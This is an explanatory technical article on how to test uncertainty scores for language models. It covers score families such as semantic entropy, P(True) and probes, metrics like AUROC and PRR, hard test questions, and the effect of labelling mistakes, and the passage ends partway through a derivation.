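# Testing Uncertainty Scores for Language Models: Separating Wrong Answers from Right Ones and Checking Claims of Superiority

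## What an uncertainty score is and what it means to test one

An uncertainty score is a number that accompanies a language model's answer and should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. Software can use it to decide whether to withhold the answer, look up the information, or pass the question to a person. Researchers have proposed dozens of these scores, under the names "uncertainty quantification" and "uncertainty estimation". *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) lists more than thirty that need only the text a model produces. Testing a score means computing it for many answers that can be checked, and seeing whether the wrong ones tend to score higher than the right ones.

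Suppose a pharmacist asks a model for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. The right answer is KRAS G12C, a mutant protein. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give this question as an example where a model sometimes answers G12C and sometimes G12D under identical instructions. Both answers sound equally plausible, and someone who had to ask is unlikely to notice that one letter is wrong. An uncertainty score is a number attached to the answer. To be useful, it would have to be higher for G12D than for G12C, or at least higher for wrong answers than for right ones over many such questions.

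Many uncertainty scores fail to separate wrong answers from right ones. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) asked nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing examination and had them give a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. GPT-3.5's confidence passed a cut-off of 98 on 95% of its right answers and 91% of its wrong ones, so a doctor could have learned almost nothing from it about whether an answer was right.

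### Tokens, probabilities and repeated sampling

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. At each step it takes the prompt and the tokens written so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token, appends it and runs the model again.

A language model usually picks each token by a weighted random draw, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose the correct mutation is KRAS G12C, and after "KRAS G12" the model gives "C" a probability of 0.7 and "D" a probability of 0.3 (invented figures). About three answers in ten will then name the wrong mutation. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At 1 the draw follows the model's probabilities, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely token. Each token also changes the context for the next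 one, so two runs that diverge at a single word can give quite different answers.

### The main families of score

The cheapest scores use the token probabilities of a single answer. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer, and a minus sign turns this into an uncertainty score:

$$U_{\text{seq}} = -\prod_{i=1}^{L} p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer, $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $L$ is the number of tokens. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a sequence probability of 0.36 and so a score of −0.36. Every factor is below 1, so long answers look uncertain merely for being long: ten tokens at 0.9 each give a probability of 0.35, and thirty give 0.04. Perplexity removes this effect by averaging over tokens:

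$$U_{\text{ppl}} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \ln p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)\right)$$

It is 1.11 for both the ten-token and the thirty-token answer. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) gives these formulas and a related score, mean token entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over the vocabulary at each step and averages the result. Whether to correct for length at all is not fully settled. Farquhar and colleagues do, but they remark that the practice has some empirical success and little theoretical justification.

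Token probabilities have a deeper trouble, which is that they mix doubt about the facts with freedom of wording. A model may be set on Paris and still divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed measuring the spread of meanings instead. Their score, semantic entropy, takes three steps: sample several answers to the same question, group the answers that mean the same, and compute the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. Two answers share a group if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a second language model makes that judgement. The formula is

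$$SE = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

where $K$ is the number of groups and $p_k$ is the share of group $k$. In the original version $p_k$ comes from adding up the probabilities of the answers in the group. A text-only version simply counts: $p_k$ is the fraction of samples that fell into the group. Farquhar and colleagues found that counting works about as well.

Take ten sampled answers about sotorasib, of which seven name G12C, two name G12D and one names some other protein. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and

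$$SE = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give $\ln 10$, or 2.30, the highest value ten samples can reach. Ten identical answers form one group with a share of 1, and since $\ln 1 = 0$, the score is zero. The formula doesn't use the right answer, so the score is zero whether all ten name G12C or all ten name G12D.

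Semantic entropy is computed for a question rather than for any one answer. Farquhar and colleagues drew their ten samples at temperature 1 but graded a separate answer drawn at temperature 0.1. The grouping can also go wrong. In one of their examples, about the launch of a television service, some samples gave the date as 1 October 1998 and others only as 1998. The procedure put these in different groups, so a harmless difference in precision counted as uncertainty.

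Another approach puts the answer back to the model. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question with its own proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and read off the probability of the token for A. They called this P(True). As an uncertainty score it becomes

$$U_{\text{P(True)}} = 1 - P(\text{True})$$

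With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) tended to be near 50%. It improved on short-answer tasks when the prompt also listed five answers sampled from the model alongside the answer being judged, but it improved less on long answers such as code. Some versions add worked examples labeled with the correct verdict, so they use a little supervision, which plain semantic entropy does not.

Stated confidence is an even simpler score. One asks the model for a number $c$ from 0 to 100 and takes $1 - c/100$. Bentegeac and colleagues requested the answer and the number in one reply. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, first collected an answer from models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5, then asked for a rating of it in a separate prompt. The number is easy for a user to read, but Wang and Zhang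 warn that it may reflect a learned style of communication more than the answer itself, and that it shifts with the wording of the prompt. Some variants ask for several candidate answers with a confidence for each, which makes the model compare them. On the licensing questions, the plain version did worse than the probability of the token for the chosen letter. That probability met the same 98% cut-off on 66% of GPT-3.5's right answers and 37% of its wrong ones, so it did help separate them, though far from cleanly.

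The last family learns from examples. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers it computes on the way to its next token. The tester collects answers, marks each one right or wrong, and fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$U_{\text{probe}} = 1 - \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

is high for wrong answers, where $h$ is the vector of activations at, say, the final token. Kadavath and colleagues built an ancestor of this called P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each question and retrained the whole model, with an extra output, to predict from the question alone what share would be right. A probe has seen correctness during training, so it can in principle flag an error that the model repeats every time. The price is dependence on the training questions: the probe that Farquhar and colleagues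 trained got worse when they moved it to a different dataset.

| Score | Formula (higher = likelier wrong) | Access needed | Extra work per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | $-\prod_i p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)$ | Token probabilities | None |
| Perplexity | $\exp(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_i \ln p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x))$ | Token probabilities | None |
| Semantic entropy | $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ | Text only if $p_k$ is a count; otherwise token probabilities | Several more samples (often 5 or 10) and a comparison of meanings |
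| P(True) | $1 - P(\text{True})$ | Token probabilities | One more call, plus any samples shown in the prompt |
| Stated confidence | $1 - c/100$ | Text only | One more line of output or one more call |
| Probe | $1 - \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ | Internal activations, and labelled answers for training | Almost none once trained |

Testers often have to rule out scores because of the access they require, shown in the access column, before they can compare the scores' quality. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and Gemini models in 2024 because their interfaces did not return token probabilities. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a comparison of sixteen scores, includes only text-based scores for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 for the same reason. Someone who tests a commercial model through its public interface may have to use stated confidence, repeated sampling, or both.

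### Four cases

Call an answer "certain" if its uncertainty score falls below some cut-off, and "uncertain" otherwise. The word then describes the score and nothing else. Certainty and correctness are separate properties, and all four combinations occur. The counts below are invented, for a batch of 100 answers:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Certain** (low score) | 60 answers. Every sample names Portugal as the country of fado music. | 10 answers. Every sample repeats the same mistake. |
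| **Uncertain** (high score) | 15 answers. The samples alternate between two valid answers. | 15 answers. The samples scatter over unrelated claims. |

The score is useful in this batch because half of the answers it marks as uncertain are wrong, compared with one in seven of those it marks as certain. But it misses 10 of the 25 wrong answers and flags 15 correct ones.

Scores based on sampling are meant to catch wrong answers that the model is uncertain about. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a version of Llama 2 what the protein STARD10 does, each sampled answer named a different cellular process that the protein supposedly regulated. They call such arbitrary errors confabulations, and they say their method does not help when a model is wrong in the same way each time.

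A model can also be uncertain and right, a less familiar combination, when a question has several good answers. *Why Don't You Know?* includes the request to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. If a model gives each faction half the time, its semantic entropy is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, although both answers are correct. With $N$ equally likely valid answers, the score rises to $\ln N$, so a high score on such a question doesn't show that the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

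Confident errors do the most damage because nothing prompts the reader to check them. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly and put them in a slightly different context, such as a child asking for help with a school project. The model then got some of them wrong. Between 10% and 40% of these wrong answers were still above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and many right answers fell below it. The models tested were small, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, but larger models have the same problem. In the clinical cases of *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 gave consistent answers across samples far more often than correct ones.

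Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, conclude from such cases that the field has made a category error, because most scores measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, and consistent outputs can be false. Semantic entropy plainly does measure consistency, as the ten identical answers show. The evidence that P(True) does too is weaker. It is a plot in which answers with high and low P(True) occupy different regions of the model's activations, but almost any quantity computed from those activations would probably show a similar separation. They exempt supervised probes because probes learn from correctness labels.

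The scores can be useful even where the premise holds. A thermometer doesn't measure infection, but doctors use it to help detect infection because fever and infection often occur together. How often inconsistency and error occur together has to be measured, and it can differ between models and between sets of questions. Semantic entropy separated wrong from right answers well above chance in the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues. But the argument does mean that a score can't be judged by its derivation or by its agreement with other scores. For one model on one dataset, Chen and colleagues compared the tenth of answers that semantic entropy rated most uncertain with the tenth that P(True) rated most uncertain. The overlap, which is the number of shared answers divided by the number of answers on either list, was 0.08. Two lists drawn at random would have had an overlap of about 0.05.

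### What a test measures

Nobody can observe how uncertain a model should have been, so a test compares uncertainty scores with the correctness of the model's answers instead. It gives each answer in a set a correctness label ("right" or "wrong") and measures how often high scores and wrong answers coincide.

Discrimination is how well a score ranks wrong answers above right ones, regardless of the scores' actual values. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Calibration is whether stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A model that gets 80% of questions right and states 80% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

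Calibration applies only to scores presented as probabilities. A semantic entropy of 0.80 nats, for example, has to be converted to a probability before its calibration can be tested. Accuracy does not guarantee calibration. In the study by Boie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 answered 90.4% of medical questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 88.6%, yet the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 9 percentage points for Gemini and 6 for Claude.

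A full test has seven steps, and each depends on the ones before it. To give an idea of the scale, Wang and Zhang ran 24 text-only scores on four models.

1. Choose the questions. Wang and Zhang drew 500 from each of four public datasets, and set aside 50 more from each to tune the scores that needed it.
2. Label each answer right or wrong. They had GPT-5.1 compare open-ended answers with a reference answer, and used simple text matching for multiple choice.
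3. Measure how well the score separates wrong answers from right ones, usually with AUROC.
4. Compute baselines on the same answers. These are existing or simple scores that a new one has to beat, and they should include crude ones such as the length of the answer.
5. Run controls for shortcuts. As Santilli and colleagues show, a score can look good merely because it and the labelling procedure both react to length.
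6. Work out whether the difference between two scores is larger than the luck of the draw would produce with that many questions.
7. Set a threshold above which the system withholds the answer or refers it to a person. A stricter threshold stops more errors and also holds back more right answers, so the choice depends on what each of those costs.

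## Choosing test questions that contain the hard cases

The result of a test depends on its questions as well as on the score. We can measure how much using the invented batch of 100 answers above. Its score takes only two values, certain and uncertain, so the AUROC is simple to calculate. Of the 25 wrong answers, 15 are uncertain (0.6), and of the 75 right answers, 60 are certain (0.8). A randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and ties with it with probability 0.44. A tie counts as half a win, so the AUROC is 0.48 + 0.44/2 = 0.70.

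Suppose the tester drops the 15 questions that have two valid answers. All the remaining right answers score as certain, so the AUROC rises to 0.80. If the tester also drops the 10 questions on which the model repeats the same mistake, the AUROC reaches 1.00, though neither the model nor the uncertainty score has changed.

In general, if a share $q$ of the wrong answers are confident errors, then

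$$\text{AUROC} = q\,A_{\text{conf}} + (1-q)\,A_{\text{other}}$$

where $A_{\text{conf}}$ is the probability that a confident error scores higher than a randomly chosen right answer, and $A_{\text{other}}$ is the same probability for the other wrong answers. The right answers can be split in the same way, into those with one valid answer and those with several. So whoever chooses the questions also chooses the weights in an average, usually without knowing it. An AUROC from one test set says little about how a score would do on another, and it becomes much more informative when the tester adds separate figures for each kind of question.

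### Questions the model cannot answer

A test needs wrong answers, so some questions have to be too hard for the model. A test set that suits a small model may be far too easy for a strong one. In *Why Don't You Know?*, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B answered 68.6% of 539 single-answer questions correctly, and GPT-4.1 answered 94.8%. Every figure for GPT-4.1's uncertainty scores on those questions therefore depends on only 28 wrong answers.

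A tester can find out which questions a model can answer by asking each one several times. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) collected six answers per question from three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the models were right all six times on about 66% of questions and wrong all six times on about 30%. On Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, the shares were about 32% and 63%. Fewer than 6% of questions fell in between. Counting right answers isn't enough to sort the failures, because a model that misses a question six times may have given six different answers or the same answer each time. A score based on agreement can catch only the failures where the answers differ.

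### Several right answers, and unclear questions

*Why Don't You Know?* was designed to isolate what happens when more than one answer could be right. It contains 539 triplets, each with three versions of a question. One version has a single answer, another accepts any item from a list, and the third lacks a detail needed to answer it. For example, a question about the first football club to win three named European trophies becomes one that mentions only "all three of those tournaments". GPT-5 drafted the versions, and graduate students checked every one and rewrote many of the unclear ones. Topic, format and answer length stay similar within a triplet, so a drop in a score's performance is unlikely to come from a change of subject.

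The study ran sixteen scores on five models. Its main measure is the prediction rejection ratio, or PRR. Withhold the answers one by one, the most uncertain first, and track the share of right answers among those that remain. The PRR compares the area under this curve with the area for a random order and for an ideal order that withholds every wrong answer first:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{area}_{\text{score}} - \text{area}_{\text{random}}}{\text{area}_{\text{ideal}} - \text{area}_{\text{random}}}$$

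A PRR of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance. These are averages over the five models for six of the scores:

| Score | Single answer | Several valid answers | Single-answer and unclear questions mixed | All three kinds mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Perplexity | 0.556 | 0.372 | 0.415 | 0.372 |
| Degree matrix (average similarity between samples) | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |
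| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density (probability of samples close in meaning to the main answer) | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All sixteen scores did worse, on average, when a question had several valid answers. Performance fell by 0.16 to 0.19 for scores built on token probabilities, 0.13 to 0.16 for scores that only compare samples, and 0.16 to 0.25 for scores that combine the two, such as semantic entropy. The performance of stated confidence fell by 0.35, taking it from second best of the sixteen to worst.

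Scores based on agreement rise because the samples differ in meaning, as in the English Civil War example. Token-based scores rise because each of $N$ equally good answers gets about $1/N$ of the probability. A score that combines the two has both problems. It is less clear why stated confidence gets worse, and how much worse it gets varies a lot between models.

Small and large models differ in a way the averages don't show. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC of semantic entropy barely changed, from 0.807 on single-answer questions to 0.813 on questions with several answers. For the much larger Llama-3.3-70B it fell from 0.847 to 0.648, and for GPT-4.1 from 0.731 to 0.620. *Why Don't You Know?* suggests that a small model may have learned only one of the valid answers and keep repeating it, while a large one has learned several and alternates between them. If that is right, the problem will get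 worse as models learn more.

Labelling errors could account for part of the drop, however. GPT-4.1 got 94.8% of the single-answer questions right but only 91.8% of those with several answers, although naming any one of several valid answers ought to be easier. The LLM judge was instructed to mark any answer not on the reference list as wrong. If a list was incomplete, the judge would therefore mark some right answers wrong, most often those from the most knowledgeable models. The comparison of the judge with a human annotator covered only the three smallest models. Anyone who adds such questions to a test should first check that the lists are complete.

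Unclear questions cause the opposite problem. The models asked what the user meant only 0% to 3.5% of the time, depending on the model. Instead, they picked one interpretation and answered it, with lower uncertainty scores than for ordinary wrong answers. The study counted every such answer as wrong, which created a large group of confident errors. This was partly due to the prompt, which discouraged clarifying questions by telling the models to "provide only the answer". A tester has to decide in advance whether an answer to an unclear question counts as wrong, and whether the model may ask for clarification.

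### Confident errors and the argument from agreement

Chen and colleagues rest much of their case against current scores on confident errors. Their argument has four steps:

1. Most scores measure agreement among a model's own outputs, or how far the model endorses its own answer.
2. Agreement is not truth, because a model can give the same false answer every time.
3. A false answer that the model repeats therefore gets a low uncertainty score and passes as if it were right.
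4. Users tend to trust confident answers, so these are the most dangerous errors, and a score that misses them creates a false sense of safety.

The claim about "most scores" is explicitly limited to semantic entropy and graph-based scores, which link sampled answers by similarity and estimate how many separate meanings they contain. It excludes probes, perplexity, token entropy and disagreement between separately trained models. The next two steps of the argument clearly hold for semantic entropy, because ten identical answers score zero whether they are right or wrong.

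But agreement can still carry information about truth, as the thermometer comparison suggested. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.847 for Llama-3.3-70B on single-answer questions, where 0.5 would be chance. Chen and colleagues anticipate this objection. They reply that easy cases dominate such averages, meaning wrong answers about which the model is visibly unsure. They are right about that too, and the formula at the start of this section shows how the two points fit together. Suppose confident errors score no higher than right answers typically do, so that $A_{\text{conf}}$ is at most 0.5. Since $A_{\text{other}}$ cannot exceed 1,

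$$\text{AUROC} \le 1 - \frac{q}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q \le 2\,(1 - \text{AUROC})$$

At an AUROC of 0.847, confident errors can make up at most 31% of the wrong answers. That is still a large share, and the score offers no protection against these errors. The scores are still useful, because a system that stops two thirds of its errors is better than one that stops none, provided nobody treats the remaining answers as verified.

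Chen and colleagues compared three scores on one model, Qwen2.5-32B, and one set of school science questions. The overlap of 0.08 between semantic entropy and P(True), mentioned earlier, was the lowest they found. The highest was 0.40, between the most uncertain 30% of answers according to P(True) and the most uncertain 30% according to a graph-based score. Two random lists of that size would overlap by about 0.18. Even at 0.40, only about 58% of the answers in one list are also in the other.

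They take this low overlap as a sign that the scores reflect different ideas of what uncertainty is. Low overlap alone can't show which score is at fault, because each may catch errors that the other misses. If they do, the choice of questions affects the ranking, because a test set with many errors of one kind will favour one score, and another set could reverse the order.

### Finding confident errors

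A random sample of questions may contain few confident errors, so testers may have to search for them. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* changed the wording around questions that a model had answered correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues extended these experiments, using questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six. Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, but switched to the arctic fox when the prompt asked for responses that were "truthful and meticulously accurate". Under prompts meant to resemble ordinary use, the models got 4% to 11% of the questions they had previously answered correctly wrong.

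Simhi and colleagues used steering to test whether the models really knew the answers. Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to push it towards truthful answers. It supplies no new facts, so it should help only where the model already has the knowledge. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of the errors on questions the model had always missed. The gap supports the distinction between the two kinds of error, although steering left most of both uncorrected.

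Depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty, 9% to 43% of the errors on known questions came with high certainty. Given the error rates above, these high-certainty errors affect at most roughly one known question in twenty, and often far fewer, so a test with 200 known questions might contain only a handful. They tend to recur on the same questions, which suggests they aren't random noise. For Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, with certainty measured by token probability, the sets of high-certainty errors under two different prompts overlapped by 26%, compared with 5% for randomly drawn errors.

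Simhi and colleagues then tested ways of preventing errors on this selected group. Methods that withhold uncertain answers did well overall but badly here, which was almost inevitable because these errors were chosen for their high certainty. It would be equally circular to select the errors with the lowest semantic entropy and then report that semantic entropy cannot detect them. The result for probes is more informative. A simple probe on the models' activations did almost as well on the selected errors as on errors in general, and it improved by a few points when the selected errors made up 65% of its training examples.

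To avoid this circularity, a tester can choose hard questions by a property fixed before anyone computes the score. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) does this with Scientist QA, a set of 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes someone in terms that fit both members of a pair and ends with a fact that rules one of them out. For example, the model must choose whether Albert Einstein or Edward Witten is the person who gave the Gibbs Lectureship and was a Foreign Member of the Royal Society but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. Two further questions, asked separately, test whether the model knows the deciding fact about each scientist.

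Error rates for frontier models ran from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning, with GPT-5.2 at 10% to 12%. Depending on the model and its reasoning setting, 36% to 80% of the errors occurred even though the model had answered both separate questions correctly. Those percentages somewhat overstate the models' knowledge, because the separate questions have yes-or-no answers and a model that guesses gets both right a quarter of the time. Six right answers out of six are much stronger evidence. When the prompt included full profiles of both scientists, six of the eight model settings made no errors.

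Hu and colleagues tested detectors on the answers of one model, Llama-3.1-8B. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.53, and two other scores based on repeated samples reached 0.55 and 0.58. Classifiers that use the model's internal activations reached 0.57 to 0.66. MiniCheck, a model that checks claims against a text, reached 0.81 when given the scientists' profiles, and 0.99 when it contrasted the two candidates. Hu and colleagues note that the comparison is unequal because only MiniCheck had the evidence. Still, the results show that evidence settles these cases when more samples from the same model do not.

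Guessing may also contribute to the low figures for uncertainty scores, along with confident errors. On a choice between two names, half of blind guesses are right, and no score can separate the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones. A small model probably guesses often on questions this obscure. But guessing for lack of facts can't be the whole explanation, because semantic entropy did no better (0.52) on the questions where the model had shown that it knew both facts.

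Strong models also make mistakes on everyday questions, which gives testers another source of hard cases. Hu and colleagues assembled 500 questions in which a tempting option breaks a practical constraint. For example, walking to a trailer's brake inspection would leave the trailer behind. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 3.6% of the questions wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%.

### How test sets differ from real use

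Most public test sets were not designed to include any of these cases. Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *From Calibration to Collaboration*, reviewed 40 methods for measuring uncertainty and the 22 test sets that at least two of the papers had used. Seventeen of the sets consisted of question answering or common-sense reasoning, but factual questions made up only 6.3% of requests in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Fifteen sets were multiple choice, a format real users almost never use. Only one, AmbigQA, deliberately included ambiguous questions.

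Devic and colleagues also asked whether each set relates to a task people would want help with, whether its questions resemble what people would type, and whether people find the task hard. Only Natural Questions and a variant of it met all three conditions. None of the sets met a further condition, that a bad decision could do harm, although two of them contain medical questions.

These conditions don't all matter equally for testing a score. Devic and colleagues want scores that help people make decisions, so they rate GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, lower because most users can solve them unaided. But testing a score for a system that automatically withholds answers requires questions that are hard for the model, whether or not people find them easy. The criticism of multiple choice is stronger. With four options, a quarter of blind guesses are right, which makes every score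 look closer to chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Fixed options also hide how widely a model's answers would vary if it could write anything.

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) use a test that is closer to how people now use models for scientific work. They collected 685,000 long answers from up to 20 open models on seven sets of science and mathematics questions, from school exams to graduate-level problems. "Long" here means that the model reasons at length towards one option or number, which can be checked exactly, so the benchmark does not cover essays that make many separate claims.

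Müller and colleagues mainly measured calibration. The most reliable confidence scores came from answer frequency, the share of a model's samples that reach the same answer. Stated confidence was systematically biased and only weakly related to correctness. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, made token probabilities less reliable by pushing nearly all the probability onto a single option. Reasoning appeared to reduce this effect in some companies' models. The answer-frequency result is further evidence that agreement among samples helps indicate whether an answer is correct, this time on problems that take several steps.

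### From small models to frontier models

Most of this evidence comes from open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. These models are cheap to run and provide access to token probabilities and activations, which commercial interfaces often don't provide.

Some weaknesses persist in reasoning models and larger models. *Why Don't You Know?* reports five text-based scores for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, both reasoning models, and all five got worse on both models when questions had several valid answers. For GPT-5.6, the PRR from counting the distinct meanings among the samples fell from 0.34 to −0.03, which is no better than withholding answers at random. Confident errors also persist as models get larger, at least over the range of sizes that Simhi and colleagues could test. Gemma-2's certainty in its errors was slightly higher with 27 billion parameters than with 9 billion.

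Results from small models are the least reliable guide to larger models when the score is stated confidence. On single-answer questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.92 for GPT-4.1. On Scientist QA, where the scores based on samples had failed for the small Llama model, most frontier models reported lower confidence when they were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort averaged 88 on right answers and 74 on wrong ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with low effort averaged 97 and 76. DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning averaged 85 on both. These are averages rather than AUROCs, so they don't show how many individual errors a threshold would catch. They do show that semantic entropy's AUROC of 0.53 on an 8-billion-parameter model doesn't generalize to every score and every model.

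The ranking of uncertainty scores can change even between neighbouring versions of one model. On questions with several valid answers, stated confidence ranked first among the five text-based scores for GPT-5.4 but third for GPT-5.6.

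## Labelling each answer right or wrong

After choosing the questions, a tester has to label every answer right or wrong. AUROC compares the uncertainty scores of the answers marked wrong with those of the answers marked right, so labelling mistakes change it even when the scores stay the same. Few researchers check for such mistakes. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 61 used software to label the answers. Only 14 of those 61 compared the software's labels with human ones.

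### The main labellers

Most labellers compare the model's answer with a reference answer that comes with the question. Labellers can disagree about an answer even when the question asks for a very simple fact. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference answer is "1813", and the model's answer is "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813."

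Human labels are the usual standard for judging other labelling methods, but they are expensive and people don't always agree. Santilli and colleagues told their annotators to decide only whether the model's answer and the reference answer meant the same thing, to accept extra detail, and to ignore their own knowledge of the subject. Ilia and Aziz had two people label the same answers and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.88 on trivia questions and 0.75 on ambiguous ones.

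Word-overlap measures count the words that two texts share. A popular one, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. If that sequence has $\ell$ words, the answer has $n$ and the reference has $m$, the usual version of the measure is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\ell}{n+m}$$

The answer about *Pride and Prejudice* has 12 words and shares one with the one-word reference, so its score is 2/13, or 0.15. The tester has to choose a cut-off above which an answer counts as right. Janiak and colleagues use 0.3, which makes this answer wrong, while a cut-off of 0.1 would make it right. Santilli and colleagues found cut-offs from 0.1 to 1.0 in earlier papers. When the reference is a single word, an answer of $n$ words scores at most $2/(n+1)$, so a cut-off of 0.3 marks every answer of six or more words wrong, even if it is correct. A wrong answer can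 also count as right. If the reference is "24 episodes" and the model answers "23 episodes", $F_1$ is 0.5, which is above the 0.3 cut-off.

Other versions have different faults. ROUGE-L recall divides $\ell$ by the length of the reference alone, so it doesn't penalise long answers, but it would accept a list of ten years that included 1813. ROUGE-2 compares runs of two words, and BLEU compares runs of four. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* that widely used implementations return zero if either text is shorter than the run. These implementations therefore mark even the bare answer "1813" wrong.

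Embedding similarity uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then measures how close the two lists are. Unlike word overlap, it can match "elevation" with "relief", which mean nearly the same on a map. But it would probably also rate "23 episodes" and "24 episodes" as close. It also needs a cut-off. Santilli and colleagues found that its agreement with people depended heavily on the cut-off, and that the best cut-off varied between question sets.

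An LLM judge is a language model that receives the question, the reference answer and the answer being tested, and replies whether the two answers mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes a prompt that never asks the judge whether it thinks the answer is correct. This restriction is useful because comparing two short texts is much easier than knowing the correct answer to every question.

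An exact check is a program that verifies an answer by a fixed rule. For example, unit tests run generated code and check its output, and a script can compare a final number or multiple-choice letter with the answer key.

| Labeller | Result for the *Pride and Prejudice* answer |
|---|---|
| Person | Right |
| Identical text | Wrong |
| ROUGE-L $F_1$, cut-off 0.3 | Wrong (0.15) |
| ROUGE-L $F_1$, cut-off 0.1 | Right (0.15) |
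| ROUGE-L recall, cut-off 1 | Right (1.0) |
| Embedding similarity | Depends on the cut-off |
| LLM judge | Right, if it compares meanings as instructed |
| Script that extracts the year | Right |

Even a good method of comparing an answer with the reference can give a wrong label if the reference is wrong. Ielanskyi and colleagues used several LLM judges to label answers to TriviaQA, then read the 15 questions on which the judges disagreed most. Most had obvious faults in the answer key. One question asked what kodkods, margays and caracals are types of, and its reference was "(Wild) at", presumably a corrupted "wild cat". Another asked who became prime minister of Canada "in November last year" without saying which year.

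### How random mistakes lower AUROC

Suppose first that the labeller's mistakes have nothing to do with the uncertainty score. Let $a$ be the share of answers marked wrong that are really right, and $b$ the share of answers marked right that are really wrong. Let $A$ be the true AUROC. To compute the measured AUROC, draw one answer marked wrong and one marked right, and ask how often the first has the higher score. There are four cases:

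- With probability $(1-a)(1-b)$ both labels are correct, and the answer marked wrong scores higher with probability $A$.
- With probability $ab$ both labels are mistaken. The pair is the wrong way round, so the probability is $1-A$.
- With probability $a(1-b)$ both answers are really right. Neither should tend to score higher, so the probability is 1/2.
- With probability $(1-a)b$ both are really wrong, and the probability is again 1/2.

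Multiplying and adding gives

$$A_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-a-b)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

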